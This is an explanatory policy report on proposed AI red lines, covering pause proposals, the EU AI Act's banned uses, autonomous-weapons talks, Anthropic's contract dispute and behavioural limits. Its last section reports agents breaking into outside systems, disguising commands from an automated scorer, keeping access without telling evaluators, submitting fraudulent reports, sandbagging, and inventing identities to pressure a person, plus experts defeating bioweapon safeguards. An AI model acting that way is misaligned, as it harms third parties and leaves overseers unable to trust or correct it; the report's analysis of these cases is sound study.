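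Perplexity is more precise than "more powerful than GPT-4", but tools and later training can make a model more dangerous without improving its prediction of text. Altman identified this weakness in 2023, when he complained that the pause letter ignored what companies were building on top of GPT-4. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, and Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. He and Brockman did not say how much more capable than people AI should be allowed to get.

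### What has become of the 2023 objections

| Proposal | What stops | What triggers the limit | What lifts it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing to lift | Nobody |
| *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | An attempt to build it | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not stated |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and some research | The size of a run or the subject of the research | Solutions to the safety problems, perhaps after decades | A coalition led by the US and China |
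| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, and superintelligence | Passage of the law | New safety rules for advanced AI; nothing for superintelligence | A new federal department |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Nothing yet | A later decision to slow down | Not stated | Governments, with tools that do not yet exist |
| Amodei's speed limit, November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve the next | A large gain in capability | 60 to 90 days, or longer if officials extend it | A government regulator |
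| OpenAI's limits, November 2026 | Progress past a threshold | Perplexity and other tests | Evidence of adequate safeguards | Not stated |

The signatories of 2023 wanted everyone to stop for at least six months, regardless of what their models could do. Since then, campaigners have mostly asked for a halt that lasts until someone is satisfied about safety, and company leaders have asked for slower progress with checks along the way. The complaint that six months was an arbitrary period doesn't apply to these proposals. Slower progress, at least, would also address much of Nora Belrose's objection that safety researchers need strong models to study, because they would keep getting new ones.

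Amodei uses a similar argument to explain why he rejected a pause in 2023 but wants to slow down now. He wrote that the idea "made little sense" when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology in bacteria. He is probably right about that research. But the signatories also wanted time to set up audits and oversight, and a company could have let in outside evaluators in 2023 just as well as in 2026.

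LeCun and Ng had thought superintelligence too remote to worry about. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence alone would burden the industry very little, which is an advantage over the original pause. The draft treaty lacks this advantage because its cap would forbid training ordinary models. Inspectors can check such a cap, but limits that are easier to measure tend to block more harmless work.

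The compute overhang is a bigger problem for the open-ended proposals than it was for a six-month pause. Scher and colleagues would track new chips but let production continue, so their coalition would have to raise the cap slowly when the halt ended. Amodei's speed limit barely raises the problem, because companies could keep training during the wait.

All of the designs still need rivals to agree. Companies now offer more than they did in 2023, and OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards. But *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno, reported that both companies kept releasing frontier models that autumn and said they meant to pace their work, not stop it. The draft treaty addresses the problem of rivals most fully, but it depends on the two governments whose leaders have shown the least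 interest in slowing down.

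## Which uses of AI should be banned outright?

Red lines on use do not restrict which systems developers may train. Seven uses recur in the proposals: launching nuclear weapons, killing without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, social scoring, passing a machine off as a person, making sexual images of children, and manipulating people at scale. Hardly anyone defends these in the abstract, but bans are hard to draft because most of these uses resemble accepted practices, such as credit scoring or advertising, that some people want to keep.

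If the wording of a ban leaves an official to weigh benefits against harms each time, it is case-by-case governance under another name.

### Nuclear launch decisions

A mistaken nuclear launch could kill millions of people and could not be reversed, and warning systems do make mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. A machine built to act on the warning would have acted on it. A state gains little from automating the launch decision except speed and a surer threat of retaliation if its leaders are dead.

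The closest thing to a rule is the Lima statement by Biden and Xi on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It has no exceptions, but it covers only the decision. A president who has a few minutes to respond to an AI-generated warning, and who chooses among targets that AI has picked, still formally makes the decision. The statement is not binding, and it does not cover Russia or any other nuclear power.

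### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has the most developed legal red lines for AI use. Article 5 of its AI Act contained eight prohibitions when it began to apply on 2 February 2025. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, added two more, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*. A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

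| Point | Prohibited practice | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Only if it distorts a decision and significant harm follows or is reasonably likely |
| (b) | Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | The same test of distortion and harm |
| (ba), new | Realistic intimate or sexual material of an identifiable person | Explicit consent; for most providers, adequate safeguards |
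| (bb), new | Sexual abuse material of children | Defences in national law; for most providers, adequate safeguards |
| (c) | Social scoring | Only if the resulting treatment is disproportionate, unjustified or in an unrelated context |
| (d) | Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Only if the prediction relies solely on profiling or personality |
| (e) | Building face databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | None stated |
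| (f) | Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety reasons |
| (g) | Using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data; some police uses |
| (h) | Live biometric identification by police in public places | Three listed purposes, with conditions |

Only the ban on scraping faces has neither an exception nor a test of harm, and even that ban covers only "untargeted" scraping, so collecting pictures of a particular suspect may fall outside it. The Act does not apply to systems that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 5 does not cover autonomous weapons or much of what intelligence agencies do.

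### Mass surveillance

Watching a whole population used to require an enormous number of people, and that difficulty protected the public even where the law did not. AI removes much of the difficulty. Anthropic has argued that powerful AI can automatically assemble scattered data into a comprehensive profile of anyone's life, at massive scale, according to Her Campus' *Automized Killings*. In the company's view, some of this is lawful only because the law has not caught up. The case for banning it outright, rather than weighing benefits and harms case by case, is that the authorities doing the weighing would usually be the same ones that want the information.

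The broadest prohibition is in UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence: "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." The sentence has no exceptions, but it doesn't define mass surveillance, and the Recommendation is not binding. A government can therefore support it and still claim that its own cameras are not mass surveillance.

Article 5 is binding and far more detailed. Real-time remote biometric identification means comparing the faces (or other bodily features) of people passing a camera with those on a list, while they are still there. The objection is that police check everyone in the square to find one person, which may frighten people away from a protest and lead to the arrest of somebody who merely looks like a suspect. Article 5 bans police from using it in public places "unless and in so far as such use is strictly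 necessary" for certain purposes. For example, police might want to find an abducted girl by matching faces on a railway station's live cameras.

1. Their country must already have a law that permits such searches. Each government can allow all the purposes in Article 5, some of them or none.
2. The search must serve a listed purpose. Police may look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or locate a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes, if it carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The girl qualifies, but a pickpocket would not.
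3. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They must take into account how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be if they did not use it, and what using it would do to the rights of everyone concerned.
4. They must have assessed the system's effect on fundamental rights and registered it in an EU database. In an emergency the registration can wait.
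5. A judge or an independent authority must approve the search beforehand, and keep it to the period, area and people that are strictly necessary. In an emergency police can start at once if they request approval within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop immediately and delete everything.
6. Police must notify two regulators of each use. Nobody may take a decision that harms a person's legal position solely because the software reported a match.

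The third and fifth steps are balancing tests of the kind a red line is supposed to make unnecessary. In practice this is a fairly strict licensing system. There is still some basis for calling it a ban, because police cannot run the search at all, however good their reason, in a country whose parliament has passed no law allowing it. The limit to "real-time" searches is probably a bigger gap than any of the exceptions, because a force that searches yesterday's recordings for the same face is outside this prohibition, although other parts of the Act apply.

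### Social scoring, manipulation and hidden machines

The fear about social scoring is that a government or company will punish people in one part of life for what they did in another. In a 2021 summary of the draft AI Act, the Council of the EU called the ban absolute and listed no exceptions, but the ban then applied only to public authorities. The final version also covers companies, and concerns systems that classify people over time "based on their social behaviour or known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics".

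The definition narrows this ban, as exceptions narrow others. A score is illegal only if it leads to bad treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. A landlord who turns down a tenant because software has marked her down for her posts about football would probably be breaking the law, but a bank that refuses her a loan after three missed repayments would not. Few people would want it otherwise, but somebody has to decide what is proportionate, and they can't do that in advance.

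The ban on manipulation has even more conditions. It covers "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". A regulator must show that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that tricks a lonely man into handing over his savings might meet all these conditions, but a system that slightly shifts a million voters, each with a different message, might well not, because nobody could show which of them would have voted differently.

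This result is awkward because scale is the main reason to treat AI manipulation differently from human manipulation. Until now, no persuader could tailor a message to every reader at almost no cost, and people cannot resist influence they do not notice. But a ban without the conditions would cover ordinary advertising and most election campaigns. Manipulation seems the least suited of the seven candidates to an absolute rule.

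Undisclosed impersonation is an easier case, yet it is missing from Article 5. Article 50 of the Act instead requires disclosure. Providers must design chatbots so that people are "informed that they are interacting with an AI system", unless this is obvious. Certain systems that the law authorises for fighting crime are exempt. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with looser rules for satire and art.

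The law firm Cooley reported that these duties kept their original date of 2 August 2026 when the EU postponed other parts of the Act. The Slovenian regulator AKOS noted that some providers of older generators got more time to label their output, but that the deferral did not cover the duties for chatbots and deepfakes.

The argument for a firm disclosure rule is strong because a company can comply by adding a line of text. If a business would lose customers by telling them they are talking to software, that is also a good reason for the rule. But a disclosure rule is narrower than a ban on impersonation. A labelled imitation of a real singer satisfies Article 50, so a singer who objects has to rely on other laws.

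### Sexual images of children, and of adults without consent

The Act's two newest bans cover "nudifier" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked, and AI-generated child abuse material. The European Commission did not propose them in its November 2025 draft, which was meant to simplify the Act. The Council added the prohibition in March 2026, while the European Parliament put forward its own version, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In the regulation's preamble, lawmakers justified an absolute rule by describing intimate images without consent as a form of sexual violence. They also wrote that synthetic abuse material risks normalising violence against children even when it is wholly artificial.

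The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits AI systems that generate realistic material of an identifiable adult's intimate parts or sexual activity without the person's "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". For children, the prohibition applies regardless of consent. The exception is for people with a "without right" defence in national law, such as police who need the material for an investigation or testers checking whether a model will produce it.

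Banning every system able to make such images might have removed most image generators from the market, so the drafters limited what providers must do. Selling a system is illegal if its purpose is to make these images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent them reliably. A customer who gets past good filters with a clever prompt breaks the ban, but the provider does not, as long as it deals with reported misuse. The Act's rules for users do not cover people acting privately rather than professionally, so a man who undresses a classmate's photograph at home would fall under criminal law instead.

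Lawyers will argue over what "reasonable and adequate" means, particularly because the preamble ties it to the state of the art, which changes. But this vagueness concerns how hard a company must try. No official can decide that the images are worth having in a particular case. By that test, the ban on abuse material is the closest thing in Article 5 to a real red line, even though its text runs to several paragraphs.

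### Weapons that kill without human control

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving the strike. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explained that whoever switches one on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid harming them disproportionately. Supporters of a ban doubt that a machine can make these judgements, and they ask who would be responsible for a massacre that nobody ordered. The UN human rights office also says that armed groups and criminals could obtain these weapons.

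Most campaigners against autonomous weapons want to ban only some of them. Warships already carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react, and few people object. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a similar position. The ban on weapons that target people is clearer than the ban on those that humans cannot meaningfully control, because "meaningfully" can be interpreted broadly.

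States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Their group of experts produced successive drafts, including *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), whose definition covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported on 4 September that the group might not agree on anything, but the group adopted its final report the same day.

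Agreement required large concessions. Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group, said its text required control and human judgement over these weapons, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Russia said states should choose their own methods of control, and saw no convincing case for new prohibitions. Another United Nations transcript records Türkiye's statement that the phrase did not require constant human control and created no new legal standard, which would mean the experts had agreed only on a description of existing law.

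Russia also argued that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm war does. This argument deserves a better answer than it usually gets. A machine does not panic or take revenge, and a weapon that reliably hit fewer civilians than soldiers do would weaken the humanitarian case for a ban. But nobody has publicly shown that such a weapon exists, and people who object on principle to machines deciding who dies would still object if it did.

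The review conference in Geneva ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on binding rules. The conference instead agreed to a two-year mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). The experts can recommend that it become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement". Max Tegmark was more critical, saying that states had agreed to talk "for the 14th year", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

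The number of states counted as supporting a ban depends on what they were asked. The ICRC cited 163 states that had backed a call in the General Assembly's First Committee to negotiate an instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Under consensus rules, any one of the three could block it, and their weapons are among those a treaty would most need to cover.

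### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2025 the American company Anthropic used a contract to set two red lines for the use of its model Claude. The deal, worth up to $200 million, supplied Claude to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War. Its terms ruled out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted Claude for "all lawful uses" and asked Anthropic to drop both limits, but the company refused.

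On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, declared the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that officials more typically apply this label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

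Part of the government's case is about authority. The Pentagon argued that private companies should not dictate how the military operates, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The signatories of the 2023 letter had similarly objected to "unelected tech leaders" making such decisions. Dario Amodei replied that operational decisions belong to the military, and that Anthropic's limits concerned only "high-level usage areas".

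The other part is about reliability. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would violate its terms. Officials feared that people could die if the model stopped cooperating mid-mission. The second incident is also in tension with Amodei's reply, because a company is involved in operations to some extent if it tells the military that a particular one breaks its terms.

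Two courts have reached different results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had retaliated against it for criticising the administration, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reported. She accepted that the department could choose its suppliers. But MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported that Hegseth had proposed compelling Anthropic to provide its technology just days before the designation. She thought this made little sense if he believed the company was a saboteur.

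On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel exclusion by two votes to one. The majority read the statute as requiring only a reasonable worry that the software might fail when needed. It did not find that Anthropic meant any harm, and it rejected the claim of retaliation. Seventeen former national security officials backed a rehearing, warning that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might get it blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration had asked the full court to refuse. Two days later Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court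 would probably take the case.

Both of Anthropic's limits are less absolute than the dispute suggests. The surveillance limit is domestic, so it does not protect foreigners. The company objects that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and it offered to help the department improve them. That objection would disappear if the models became reliable enough, so the limit is closer to a capability threshold than to a red line. The department demanded freedom to use Claude for anything lawful, but that does not mean it planned to build autonomous weapons.

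### Where governments agree

Governments agree most readily to vague wording. All of UNESCO's members could reject mass surveillance because none of them had to define it, and Russia could join the experts' consensus on human control while insisting that each state should choose its own methods. The ban on sexual images is unusual because it is both detailed and popular. EU lawmakers took it from first draft to signed law in about four months, presumably because no army, police force or large industry wanted to defend the practice.

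Surveillance and autonomous weapons are harder to ban because the governments writing the rules also buy the technology. Some of the exceptions they make are reasonable, since most people would want police to use surveillance to find an abducted girl. But a government that gives itself an exception for emergencies usually also decides what counts as an emergency, so the requirement for a judge's approval in Article 5 of the EU AI Act matters more than the word "prohibited". Weapons have no equivalent safeguard, and the next two years of expert talks will not create one unless the states that build the weapons agree to it.

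## Which capabilities and behaviours should no AI system have?

Bans on autonomous weapons or social scoring restrict what people may do with AI, but they do little about software that does something nobody asked for. This happened repeatedly in 2026, when agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered outside organisations' computers without permission. Behavioural red lines cover such cases, as well as requests for help with dangerous projects such as making a biological weapon.

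### Three lists

Scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing in March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on five red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also makes developers responsible for showing that their systems will not cross them. Senior Chinese officials were enthusiastic when the scientists presented the proposal on the second day, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

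In their 2025 article for the World Economic Forum, Russell and his co-authors explored nine limits, but stressed that listing a limit did not mean they wanted it in regulations. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines give four behavioural examples and do not campaign for any specific one either.

| Subject | IDAIS, 2024 | World Economic Forum, 2025 | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
|---|---|---|---|
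| Self-replication | Being able to copy itself without human approval and assistance | Making copies of itself autonomously | Developing or deploying systems capable of it without human authorization |
| Self-improvement | Same rule; includes building new systems of similar or greater ability | Not listed | Same rule, if the improvement is significant |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Substantially increasing anyone's ability to design them | Helping malicious actors develop them | Deploying systems that help develop them |
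| Computer intrusion | Being able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks autonomously | Any unauthorized access | Uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Deception | Being able to mislead designers or regulators consistently about the other red lines | Posing as a human | Listed as a use, not a behaviour |
| Power | Acting to increase its own power unduly | Not listed | Not listed |
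| Shutdown | Not listed | Not listed | Developing systems that people cannot terminate immediately after losing control |
| Harm to individuals | Not listed | Physical attacks, defamation, unauthorized surveillance, disclosing private information, discrimination | Not listed as a behaviour |

Only self-replication, weapons of mass destruction and computer intrusion are on all three lists. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lists share authors. Russell and Yoshua Bengio both signed the Beijing statement, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and they also signed the Global Call. The campaign's organisers say the same six risk domains came up independently at each of their workshops, but the same organisers ran all the workshops.

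The Global Call adapts its rule on shutdown from The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), drawn up by a civil-society coalition. The 2018 "termination obligation" requires an institution that has set up an AI system to terminate it if human control is no longer possible, but by then the institution may be unable to. The Global Call's version would forbid anyone to develop a system that people could not stop. This avoids the problem, but the developer would have to know in advance that it could always stop the system.

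In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues called the Beijing list "somewhat ad hoc" and tried to derive a list from how a disaster unfolds. Something triggers a failure, the system starts to do harm, and the harm spreads until it threatens humanity. A red line can remove the trigger, help people react quickly to the failure, or slow the spread. Their four proposed rules are that AI must not be able to bypass effective human oversight, help anyone act against whole populations without consent, change the operating rules of infrastructure without authorization, or independently research technologies that do not benefit humanity.

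The rule about whole populations has no counterpart in the Beijing statement. Zeng and colleagues give the example of someone who gains control of every self-driving car. They admit that their rules need further definition. This is a serious difficulty, because a regulator would have to decide which technologies benefit humanity, and people disagree about that even for existing technologies.

Yi Zeng has also paired these limits with "human redlines". The one in *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* is that people must not give up meaningful and sufficient control. The rules in the table don't prevent this. A government could hand one decision after another to reliable software until no official understood the results well enough to overrule it, and no AI system would have broken any of those rules.

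### Copying and improving itself

Operators can shut a system down only if they know where it is running. A system that had copied itself onto other people's computers could keep running after the developer switched off its own servers. Russell and his co-authors add that copies can amplify whatever harm a system does.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested how close models are to self-replication. Its tests divide replication into four stages: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that define it), obtaining computing power, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install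 copies and keep access to the machines.

These percentages can understate the risk of self-replication, because an agent may need to succeed only once. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of completing each of the four stages, independently of the others. It would have a 13% chance of completing all four in a single attempt, but a 94% chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent attempts.

The example probably exaggerates the danger in 2025, because the later stages were harder and a real agent would also have to avoid notice. The UK AI Security Institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and had no evidence of any trying to replicate without a prompt. The institute claims that a model unable to do the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but it does not claim that a model able to do them all can.

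*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. It called the evidence on self-replication "speculative" because the two available studies had conflicting results. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, so he had no obvious motive to understate the danger.

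Newer research is more worrying. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that several models hacked vulnerable machines and copied themselves onto them, and that the copies could do the same. The Global Call's organisers cite a forecast in which the experts' median date for AI able to replicate and spread on the internet was 2027. The 2026 result came slightly earlier, but spreading across the internet is harder than copying onto machines known to be vulnerable, so the forecast may still prove about right.

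The main reason to limit self-improvement is that when machines design better machines, as I. J. Good described, each generation may arrive before anyone has checked the last. The Beijing scientists would require both human approval and human assistance, while the Global Call would require only authorization. A company that approved a fully automated project to build its next model would therefore break the Beijing rule but not the Global Call's.

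Evidence on self-improvement is less direct than evidence on replication. The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2023 models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, but by mid-2025 they completed over 40% of them. These results measure programming, which AI research needs, but are weak evidence of whether a model can choose a good research question. Dario Amodei's claim that AI has been speeding up its own development since about summer 2026 is more directly relevant, though he competes in the industry he was describing. Neither the test results nor his claim shows that a system has improved itself without approval.

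### Help with weapons of mass destruction

Proposals often group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together as CBRN. The fear is that AI will give a malicious person knowledge that used to take years of training. An AI system could do this harm just by answering questions, without escaping or resisting anyone.

Most of the available evidence concerns biology. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether frontier models helped people without a scientific background write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for people who used a model as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because this figure compares odds rather than success rates, a 20% success rate in the internet group, for instance, would correspond to about 54% in the model group.

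Turning a feasible protocol into a weapon is still difficult, because someone has to carry out the steps and laboratory work goes wrong in ways that instructions do not anticipate. Models can help with these problems too, and the best scored almost 90% higher than human experts on the institute's questions about fixing failed experiments. In the institute's internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This pattern does not show how much the model helped, because the keenest novices may have both used it more and worked harder.

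Whether current systems cross the Beijing line depends on what counts as a "substantial" increase in someone's ability to design a weapon. Russell and his co-authors admit that advice on weapons is hard to define because its effect depends on the user's intent and background. A textbook paragraph that is useless to a beginner might give a trained biologist exactly the information they were missing. The Global Call's organisers report that companies' assessments of biological misuse risk in 2025 ranged from medium at Anthropic to high at OpenAI. These are the companies' own labels, so they do not show that OpenAI's models were more dangerous.

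Companies try to stop models from giving such help by training them to refuse and by monitoring conversations. The institute found ways around these safeguards in every system it tested. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the safeguards on one system and more than seven hours on another released six months later. This is progress, but neither system reliably followed a rule against helping with weapons. A determined expert could get answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

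The evidence is much weaker for nuclear weapons, which require knowledge and also materials that a model cannot supply, such as enriched uranium. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons began listing AI misuse risks in a March 2026 report, and the Global Call's organisers suggest using that report as a basis for more precise limits.

### Breaking into computer systems

Russell and his co-authors object to unauthorized intrusion because it violates property rights, threatens privacy and national security, and undermines human control. It undermines control because an agent that can enter other computers may obtain passwords, money or computing power that its operator never gave it. A rule against intrusion therefore also helps prevent self-replication.

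In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found that the best models completed half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks on average, up from less than 9% in late 2023. Also in 2025, it tested the first model to complete a task that would normally require ten years' experience. But models still struggled with realistic attacks that needed several steps in a row.

The events of 2026 went well beyond these results. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists the disclosures:

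- OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Australia's prime minister said in September that an OpenAI agent had also entered a government health statistics portal, though it had not reached any personal information.
- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests.
- Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company.
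- Google confirmed on 18 September that a Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found its three cases, or about one in every 47,000 runs. This rate is a poor guide to how models behave when they have the opportunity, because such a case could occur only in runs where the model had internet access.

Many critics blame the companies' poor security. They have a point, since Anthropic had told its models to break into a computer in a fictional exercise, and Meta's model got online through a configuration error. A model that attacks a real company it has mistaken for part of an exercise is dangerous, but a better test environment would probably have prevented the attack.

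In another case, which is harder to excuse, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure a real person into approving malware during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model was "very difficult to shift" from the attack even after being told that it was dealing with real people, but that newer models were less likely to do this. By contrast, an unreleased Anthropic model in a different case stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real, according to Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control*. Anthropic called this encouraging but said it needed more tests.

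The number of incidents is in dispute. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* noted that the higher figure does not mean 80 successful attacks and that no court has tested the allegations.

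All three lists include computer intrusion, but these incidents clearly broke only the World Economic Forum's rule, which covers any unauthorized access. The Beijing rule concerns systems able to cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. Hugging Face reported limited damage, though agents that could enter its production systems could probably have caused more. The Global Call would forbid releasing agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, and nothing disclosed so far shows that a company has done so.

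Russell sees the incidents as a more general warning. In November he said OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure to the agents, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. If he is right, the agents may also have broken the Beijing rule against seeking power, depending on what "unduly" means in that rule. The activity inside Hugging Face ended after about two and a half days, so this was not the permanent loss of control that the 2023 signatories feared.

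### Deception and resistance to shutdown

The Beijing scientists limited their ban on deception to misleading designers or regulators about the other red lines. A ban on every false statement would stop a model from writing fiction or playing poker. They banned this narrower kind of deception because a developer that misunderstands its own system cannot know whether the system will obey any other rule. For a similar reason, Zeng and colleagues treat oversight as the foundation of their other rules.

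The evidence of deception is better than the evidence of self-replication but still limited. Uuk and colleagues rated deception "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious flaws, not that deception is unlikely. In several experiments, models had pretended to accept their developers' aims or secretly pursued other ones. But the situations were usually artificial, and researchers could not tell whether the models were pursuing a goal or repeating patterns from their training.

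A model might also deliberately do badly on a test to appear less dangerous, which researchers call sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that models could do this when told to, sometimes so subtly that automated monitors missed it. It had not yet detected any models doing so on their own.

Some 2026 cases are closer to what the Beijing scientists had in mind. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack found agents disguising the commands they ran in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, according to *The Intruder That Answers To No One*, an andmagazine commentary that relays press reports. The agents were deceiving an automated scorer, not people. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that an OpenAI model kept its access to an organisation's internal system after the changes it had made there were reversed, and did not tell the evaluators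 what it had done. In October a model that was supposed to check another model's work tried to submit fraudulent reports. None of these cases shows that a system can mislead its designers *consistently*, which is the Beijing rule's threshold, since OpenAI eventually noticed.

Bengio has suggested that training may cause some of this behaviour. If the software that scores a model fails to detect cheating, it rewards the model, and training makes the model more likely to cheat again. He offered this as a hypothesis about the Hugging Face attack.

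The case for a shutdown rule is that people need to be able to correct mistakes they did not foresee. Uuk and colleagues found some evidence that models act to preserve themselves, but only from a few studies or narrow experiments. Companies have had trouble stopping agents even when the agents did not resist. OpenAI noticed the suspicious activity on 19 July, about six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended. California alleges that in a September incident OpenAI detected an escaped agent within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours. A rule that only requires companies to be able to stop their systems would therefore not ensure that they stop them in time.

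### Skills that also serve defence and safety

Finding a security flaw in order to fix it takes much the same skill as breaking in. According to andmagazine, which drew on press accounts, AI helped uncover two critical flaws in the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, and American agencies told organisations to patch them immediately. The FBI warned in the same month that criminals were using an AI tool to automate intrusions. A ban on models that can find flaws would have deprived defenders of help, while criminals who already had copies would have kept them.

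The Global Call's organisers try to allow for defence. Among other things, they would prohibit the uncontrolled release of agents that find and exploit unknown flaws faster than defenders can patch them. This is sensible as policy, but it makes the limit depend on how fast defenders can patch. If software companies learned to patch twice as fast, an agent that had been illegal to release could become legal without changing.

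Authorization is a clearer test for intrusion. A bank can hire a company to attack its systems and report the weaknesses, and an agent doing that work would not break Russell's rule against unauthorized access. But the agent must stay within the systems the bank has agreed to, and in 2026 several agents went outside the systems they were authorized to access.

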